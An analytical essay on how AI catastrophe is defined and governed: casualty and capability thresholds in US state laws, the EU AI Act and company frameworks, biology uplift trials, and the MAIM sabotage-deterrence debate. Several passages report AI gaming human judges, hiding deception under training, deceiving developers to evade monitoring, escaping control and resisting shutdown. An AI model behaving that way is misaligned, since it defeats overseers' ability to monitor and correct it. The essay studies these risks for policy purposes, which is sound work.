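Willis and colleagues compared AI to petrol on a fire because it mostly makes other dangers worse, whereas an asteroid or a bomb does physical damage. They wrote that someone could use AI to help cause a disaster, or that an AI system inside a critical network could pursue a goal its designers had specified badly. For instance, a system that advised commanders might wrongly report an incoming nuclear attack. They found too little evidence to judge how likely an AI catastrophe was, and "inadequate evidence" that AI's effect on existing dangers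 would amount to a global catastrophic risk within 30 years.

The available numbers on AI came from surveys. In 2022, 559 machine learning researchers gave a median 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. An identical survey in 2016 had also given 5 per cent, and a similar one in 2019 had given 2 per cent. Willis and colleagues reasonably treated these as a record of opinion in the field, although their table on nuclear war did include forecasters' opinions.

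They went further on the possibility that AI systems might take control from people, writing that there was "no compelling evidence" this could happen in the next 30 years. The two articles they cite are weak support. One is about whether AI systems could be conscious, but a system could escape control without being conscious. The other is about whether the abilities of language models really appear as suddenly as some researchers had claimed, but abilities that grow steadily can still become dangerous. Their own chapter also describes experiments relevant to loss of control. In one, human judges rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover in front of the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball. In another, training meant to remove deceptive behaviour sometimes taught a model to hide it better. Neither experiment shows that a takeover is likely, but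 they are a reason to leave the question open, as Willis and colleagues did for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe in general.

Their general advice was to write plans for hazards where the evidence is adequate, fund research on the others, and adapt to uncertainty that research cannot remove. For AI, they thought planning for recovery was "not applicable", because nobody could say what people would be recovering from. That seems too strict. The strategy Congress ordered starts from failed infrastructure, whatever the cause, and a city without power needs water and food whether a volcano or a faulty AI system caused the outage.

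### Whose values, and when to act

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, that Bostrom set the threshold "incredibly and unnecessarily high", which puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, argued more broadly that its leading definitions rest on contested values, including the hope that technology will produce a vast future population. They thought a small and unrepresentative group should not settle such questions for everyone, and wanted a wider range of people and methods.

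The value placed on future lives greatly affects the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that 80 trillion people might still be born. If each counts equally, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 80 million lives, about as many as cancer kills in eight years. The political scientist Joseph Nye called the result of such reasoning a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others worry that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people already harmed by climate change or biased software.

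Defenders of the field reply that giving no weight to future people is also a value judgement, and a hard one to justify. A planner can also make the case for reducing catastrophic risk without counting future people. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.83 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 amounts to more than 6 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people alive now. Willis and colleagues tried to write an assessment that people on both sides could use. The Act's definition of existential risk also avoids much of Cremer and Kemp's objection, because people can recognise extinction without having a view of the ideal future.

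An official might make the more practical objection that the words "significantly harm or set back human civilization" do not make clear when to act. FEMA already uses minimum levels of deaths or economic damage to decide which events belong in its national risk assessment. Willis and colleagues used the UN paper's 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, but only alongside other measures. The vague wording does little harm in the Act, because DHS has to write its assessment whether or not any particular event would qualify. It would do more harm in a rule that required a company to stop work or report an accident, because the company would have to know at the time whether the rule applied.

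## 2023 to 2026: casualty, cost and capability thresholds for advanced AI

Several American states have passed laws that require companies building frontier models to publish safety plans and report certain accidents. The laws also set the number of casualties at which a risk from AI becomes catastrophic. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates the same models without a casualty figure. The companies also set their own thresholds, which depend mostly on what a model can do.

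### The executive order and the vetoed bill

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications), and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials were worried about models that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control by deception. The order set no casualty threshold and used the amount of computing as a rough stand-in for these abilities, because a company knows how much it will use before training starts but can test for an ability only afterwards. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the computing threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

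California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill's definition of that term covered mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. Certain cyberattacks, and crimes a model committed with little supervision, also counted if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One draft applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

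Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the milder successor. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in 2027, a tenth of the threshold, and the new model would be no less dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but lawmakers would have to adopt them.

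### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. It must also happen in one of three ways:

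- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 51 serious injuries would qualify even if no one died. An earlier draft set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and lawmakers later halved it. Neither number seems to come from a calculation based on past disasters, like the Army's in 1955.

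The two thresholds imply that losing $20 million of property is about as bad as one death or serious injury. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the ratio is plausible. But a billion dollars is a low threshold for software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and an insurance firm estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion. Much of that was lost business, though, and SB 53 is unclear on whether that counts as loss of property.

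The law also leaves out some large disasters. An American military strike that a model helped to plan would not count if it was lawful, however many people it killed. Nor would an attack that relied on information the attackers could have found in much the same form without a model. If a criminal supervises a model at every step while it shuts down a city's hospitals, the attack does not fit the second route because it has meaningful human supervision, and it probably doesn't fit the third because the model never escaped anyone's control. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

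SB 53 doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material". Suppose a company estimates that its model has a one in 100,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 5 million people. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year, but a lawyer could argue that a danger so improbable isn't material. The company has to choose its own likelihood threshold, much as reviewers have to decide what "substantial" means under the American biology policy of 2026.

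The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, in practice about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Each must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities and what it does about them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, provided the company follows its own framework and tells the truth about it.

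SB 53 uses different thresholds for the accidents that companies must report, which it calls critical safety incidents. A company must report losing control of a model if this causes at least one death or injury. The same threshold applies if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. This applies only when the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies must report other incidents only if a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm, so the threshold of 50 applies.

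### New York and Illinois

In 2025, New York's legislators passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it entirely with California's text. Her compromise with the sponsor kept some of New York's provisions but adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and she signed the final version in March 2026. The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as loss of property, so it can't turn a minor incident into a billion-dollar one.

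Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies the definition, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Companies in New York and Illinois will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In all three states they have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, which begin in 2028.

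### The European Union's test

The European Union has regulated general-purpose AI models since 2025 under its AI Act, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines without a casualty figure. Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", and officials presume that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit, which answers part of Newsom's objection, and can change the limit without new legislation.

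The European Union defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might qualify in 2026 but not in 2030, once newer models had overtaken it, even though the pathogen would be just as deadly. A fixed test of ability would avoid this, but officials would have to decide which abilities matter.

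The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of harm than the American state laws. *Recital 110*, part of its explanatory preface, mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content. Companies can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies always to assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The state laws have no counterpart to the last of these. A model that swung an election by deceiving millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under the Act even if nobody was injured.

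For each risk, the company estimates likelihood and severity, decides whether the result is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) asks signatories to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. European law therefore comes closer than American law to the textbook idea of risk as probability combined with severity, but it sets no maximum for either.

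### High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

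On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers while limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, but it only determines which safeguards the company must have in place before it continues work.

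Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help better-resourced teams with expert support make novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The COVID-19 comparison makes CB-2 one of the few AI thresholds on the scale of earlier planning for nuclear war. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, 300,000 times the smallest number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe under California's law.

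Both companies test a model for an ability and assume that somebody will misuse it, whereas the general purpose criterion for germs depends on who will use them and why. The companies' approach makes sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but "significantly help" is as vague as "material" or "substantial", and the company decides what it means.

The next table sorts these texts by the five ways of defining a catastrophe. Every text mentions certain classes of weapon, and none gives a probability.

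| Text | Class of weapon | Consequences | Likelihood | Planning scenario | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | CBRN | No figure | "Serious risk" | None | Three dangerous abilities; reports above 10²⁶ operations |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | CBRN | Mass casualties or $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | None | Large, costly models |
| California, New York and Illinois | CBRN, as one of three routes | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | None | Each company sets its own, above 10²⁶ operations |
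| EU AI Act and code | CBRN, as one of four risks | No figure | Each company decides what is acceptable | Companies write their own | Matches the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| OpenAI (2025) | Biological and chemical | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure | Companies write their own | High and Critical |
| Anthropic (2026) | Chemical and biological | "Catastrophic", with COVID-19 as a yardstick for CB-2 | No figure | Companies write their own | CB-1 and CB-2 |

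### Sixty deaths and $400 million

Suppose a small extremist group with no chemist uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. The attack kills 60 people, injures nobody else seriously, and does $400 million in damage, mostly through contamination. The model's instructions were better than anything the group could have found elsewhere.

| Text | Does the attack cross the threshold? |
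|---|---|
| California | Yes, on deaths alone. The company has 15 days to report it |
| New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Yes, on deaths alone. The company has 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | No threshold for deaths. The company must report any death its model causes, directly or indirectly |
| SB 1047 | Probably, if 60 deaths are "mass casualties", which the bill did not define |
| Executive Order 14110 | No threshold for harm. The company would have reported the model when it trained it |
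| OpenAI | No. The toll falls far short of thousands, though the attack might show that the model had reached High |
| Anthropic | No figure. The attack would be strong evidence that the model had reached CB-1 |

The results under state law depend heavily on how the 60 people died. If the group had followed a recipe from a published book and used the model only to translate it, the attack would not count. If the model had been running the station's signals and caused two trains to collide through a simple error, the crash would not count either, unless the model had evaded its operator's control. If the group had attacked two stations on different days and killed 30 people in each, a company could argue that these were separate incidents, each below the threshold. If only 45 people had died, the same attack might never appear in California's statistics, although it would have given regulators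 the same warning.

That last case is a reason to require reports based on capability as well as casualties. New York and California already do this for deception, which a company must report even if no one has been hurt. They could also require a report whenever a company learns that its model has given expert-level help to someone trying to make a weapon.

The 1964 standard for assured destruction was 55 million Soviet deaths, about 1.1 million times California's threshold and 55,000 times the lowest figure that could count as "thousands" under OpenAI's definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe, so researchers and legislators can use the word for death tolls that differ by a factor of about 100,000.

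Much of the difference comes from what the thresholds are for. McNamara was deciding how much damage American missiles had to be able to do, and a low number would have meant buying too few of them. A legislator deciding when a company must write a report can choose a low number because a report costs little. A low threshold also gives officials a chance to learn from small disasters, which Bostrom thought impossible with the largest ones.

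But the low number makes the results easier to misread. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised yearly totals of critical safety incidents. A total of 20 could mean 20 episodes in which a model deceived its developer and nobody was hurt, or 20 nerve-gas attacks. Readers could misjudge it as they could American statistics on weapons of mass destruction, which include pipe bombs. The office could avoid this by publishing a separate total for each kind of incident.

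### What the uplift trials measured

The thresholds for biological weapons depend on uplift. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks.

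| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure was well within what chance would produce. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

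The null result is only limited evidence of safety because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, since an increase to 40 per cent would have been obvious.

Hong and colleagues tested weaker models that are now more than a year old, so their results do not directly conflict with Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 reached CB-1. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Such a trial might support Anthropic's finding.

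In 2024 RAND and OpenAI separately found no significant improvement when people used the models of the time to plan a biological attack or answer questions about one. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as a control group on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems solved at a computer. Novices doing laboratory work have gained much less, if anything, probably because it also requires manual skill.

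Trials measure how much a model raises a participant's chance of success, which is only one of the numbers a planner needs. If 100 people a year tried to make a dangerous pathogen, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, one would succeed every 100 years on average. An uplift of 1.4 would shorten that to 71 years, and an uplift of 2.62 to 38 years. If the model also persuaded five times as many people to try, the 38 years would fall to about eight. Trials can't measure that effect, because all their participants have already agreed to try. Trials of novices also can't show how much a model would help a trained team, which is the concern behind CB-2.

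### Who sets the tolerance

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that by setting these thresholds themselves, AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will put up with, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. They argue that a society should settle its tolerance first, and engineers can then work out whether a system meets it. AI companies have instead started with their own capability tests and never stated a tolerance.

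Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of acceptable risk. Starr thought that in a democracy the expert's job ended with measuring the risk. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level people accept in everyday life, and a design target of one in 100 million. (Khlaaf and West also give the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times higher. The stricter figure better fits Starr's description of it as a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards.)

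Applied to the whole American population of about 340 million, the design target allows 3.4 deaths a year. An AI attack that killed 51 people could then happen about once every 15 years, and one that killed 10 million about once every 3 million years. No AI company has claimed to meet such a standard, and none could show that it did. Khlaaf and West can't show that the companies accept more risk than nuclear engineers did, because the companies publish no figure to compare, and the lack of a figure is a large part of their complaint.

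They also compare AI with the safety levels that engineers use for protective equipment, such as emergency shut-off valves. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, up to once in ten. An AI company's filter that blocked 99.5 per cent of requests for help with a weapon would reach the second-loosest of the four levels. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one in 200 chance of getting through, someone who tried 200 different wordings would have about a 63 per cent chance of success. The engineers' table would therefore make the filter look safer than it is, because a valve does not face an opponent who keeps looking for the conditions in which it fails.

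Khlaaf and West want every safety claim tied to a particular use, because a system that is safe for drafting letters may not be safe for choosing targets. This is a strong argument about AI in weapons and command systems, their main subject, but a weaker one about a general model that anyone can rent, because the company can't list every use in advance and customers hide the worst ones. For such a model, testing what it could do for an attacker is a reasonable substitute. Khlaaf and West also call the claimed dangers speculative, which was easier to defend before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026.

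They make the older standards sound more democratic than some of them were. The public could take part in licensing civilian reactors, but Carl Walske set the limits for nuclear weapons in a letter, and the 1957 study that proposed odds for accidental explosions was secret. Still, Walske worked for the government rather than for a company selling the weapons, and because he stated a number, later critics had something definite to dispute.

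Developers reply that nobody can yet calculate the probability they are being asked to limit. Reactor engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, whereas an AI company would have to guess how many people want to cause an epidemic and how much a model would help them. Testers can already check a model's capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the AI governance researchers Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that companies should state how much risk is acceptable and use it to help choose their capability thresholds, but that risk estimates were not yet reliable enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model.

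Companies also say they never meant their frameworks to replace the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a summit in Britain in November 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation. This has proved partly true, since California, New York and Illinois now require the kind of framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. In New York a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

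The reply explains why companies test capabilities, but not why they should also decide how much danger is acceptable. A government could set a tolerance, as an Army office did in 1955, treat it as a rough goal open to revision, and ask companies to argue that they meet it. The argument would contain guesses, but outsiders could challenge each one.

Companies can also loosen a threshold after setting it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, lists frameworks for five but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic has since replaced the version listed there and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. The state laws permit such a change if the company publishes the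 new text and its reasons within 30 days. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check whether companies follow their frameworks, but the law does not require them to assess whether the thresholds are strict enough.

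## 2023 to 2026: whether AI should be handled like a strategic weapon

State laws and company frameworks treat a frontier model roughly like a dangerous product, whose maker must test it and report accidents. Some strategists think the greater danger is that one country will use AI to dominate the others. They want governments to treat the most advanced systems as strategic weapons, which could decide a war or overturn the balance of power. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote in TIME that countries should agree to halt frontier training and be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the agreement.

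### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turned the threat of attack into a theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Hendrycks restated the case six months later with a colleague, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the reasoning most clearly:

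1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system peacefully.
3. If the country lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too, so they have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
4. They will therefore try to disable it before it is finished.
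5. They are able to, because frontier models need huge data centres that are hard to hide, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt.
6. Expecting this, each government will hold back from a bid for dominance.

A government might first sabotage a rival's training run in secret, then mount open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and work towards inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments guard enriched uranium.

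The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a government threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would strike first to stop a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

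Game theory gives the scheme partial support. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each country gains by harming the other, no matter what the other does. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is how well the United States does and the second is how well China does.

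| | China leaves American projects alone | China sabotages them |
|---|---|---|
| United States leaves Chinese projects alone | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back too. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This result supports the fourth step of the argument, that governments will attack each other's projects. It doesn't support the sixth, because the threat of sabotage deters neither country in this game. Repeating the game can make restraint worthwhile, since a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds, but this works less well if a player might win outright and escape punishment.

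### Detection, red lines and escalation

A government can only stop a dangerous project if it notices it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, explains why this is difficult. Spies can count chips and data centres, but satellite photographs do not show better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had taken far less computing than they expected. Rivals would also have to watch a dozen or more American companies, and each government has reason to publish false information about its progress. A spy with enough access to judge a rival's progress can probably also steal its work.

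A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Suppose its leaders think that letting a rival win would be 100 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, and that an attack would certainly work. By that reasoning, they should attack if they think there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that the project is dangerous. This is nearly the same threshold as Dick Cheney's 1 per cent, but the target would be a country with nuclear weapons.

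Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme, and that governments could add inspections later. The first point is fair. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt frontier development, points out that the second is circular. Governments are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they can't make a precise threat until inspections show them what they are threatening.

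A government also has to decide what would justify an attack on a rival's AI project. Hendrycks has suggested that the threshold be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which he expects would take months to produce a superintelligence. MIRI objects that this threshold comes very late, and that a company could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If the share keeps rising, it is hard to say when a rival should act.

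Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has tested where the line is. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, so a rival is unsure only how Washington would react. Automated research happens on a company's own servers, so a rival would also be unsure whether it was happening at all.

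Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough to deter anyone. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games on the race to superintelligence, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed their projects but did not stop them. Delay alone may not remove the advantage of finishing first. If one country has 24 months of work left and another has 30, and sabotage halves the speed of both, they finish after 48 and 60 months, so the leader's margin grows from six months to twelve.

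Hendrycks and Khoja say the scheme would still help, because a rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by continuing. But protection takes time, and a government that expects an attack next year may hurry to finish this year.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND argue that the threat is dangerous and not credible. They say that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that a doctrine of striking on ambiguous evidence could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also think such a doctrine reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

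Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that it is unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting what governments will do or recommending it. The prediction is more convincing than the recommendation, because governments would quite likely try to disrupt a project they thought would subjugate them. But announcing the threat wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer, and the critics give good reasons to think it could lead to an earlier attack.

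### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect its networks and infrastructure so that no sudden advance could disarm it. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* for an AI industry that could survive an attack, drawing on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

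Both proposals work best if AI improves gradually. Mazarr expects it to improve in thousands of small steps and unevenly across fields, so no country would gain an overwhelming advantage at a single moment. The record so far mostly supports him. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its index of model abilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But people still directed most AI research during that period, and Hendrycks's argument is about what happens when they no longer do.

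LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, has published an argument that nuclear deterrence remains the most important element of the race for advanced AI. If the loser still has submarines that can destroy the winner's cities, the winner cannot dictate to it. The sabotage theory therefore depends heavily on the claim that superintelligence could defeat nuclear forces, and nobody has shown how it would.

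### Electricity and the five problems

Critics of the weapon comparison often compare AI to electricity instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to change the economy because firms must reorganise their work around it, as factories did when electric motors replaced steam. They would rather prepare society for misuse than try to restrict who holds advanced models. Hendrycks and colleagues consider comparisons with electricity and ordinary software inadequate because of AI's military uses. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the pace of change in ordinary business, but attackers could use AI before industry has reorganised around it.

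Jim Mitre of RAND presented a more useful division of the subject to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. He drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million of the world's best programmers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists these dangers:

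| Problem | Mitre's example | Closest older danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that disables the enemy's ability to reply in kind | A nuclear first strike |
| Systemic shifts | Armies that adopt AI well overtake those that do not | Electricity and earlier industrial change |
| Empowered non-experts | A "malicious mentor" explains how to make a weapon | Catastrophic terrorism |
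| Artificial entities | A system escapes, acts on its own and resists being turned off | None |
| Instability | Countries start a war because they misjudge a rival's progress | The Cold War false alarms |

The last column is a rough comparison that Mitre does not make himself. It shows why people use different analogies, since each fits only one or two of his problems. MAIM is aimed at wonder weapons and instability. It would do little to stop a non-expert with a stolen model, and it would affect artificial entities only by discouraging the projects that might create them. Mitre also told the senators that being first to a new technology has historically mattered less than adopting it well, which weakens the case for a race.

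### What scholars use the nuclear comparison for

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history and sorted them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

Most of the scholars agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy. They often discuss an "IAEA for AI" but usually stress its limits, since software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. There has also been no shared shock like Hiroshima to bring governments together. Several take the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. In one model that Hatz describes, spending on safety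 can raise the risk, because it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner.

Her central finding is that scholars use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They take from it a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, examples of what is likely to fail, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before. Critics therefore can't dismiss the comparison just by listing the differences. But she included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so her sample leans towards people who already found the comparison useful. Her study can't show whether they would have learned more from aviation or epidemics.

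### Four tests of the comparison

A more direct test is to ask which of the older definitions of catastrophe still work when planners apply them to AI.

| Feature of nuclear weapons | Definition that still works for AI | Definition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| They need a material that inspectors can count | Danger by activity, as in 1946, for training a model | Danger by quantity, once someone has copied the model |
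| Physics predicts much of the damage | Planning scenarios, and casualty thresholds after the event | Assured destruction |
| Governments own them | Safety limits like those for civilian reactors | Treaty limits on national arsenals |
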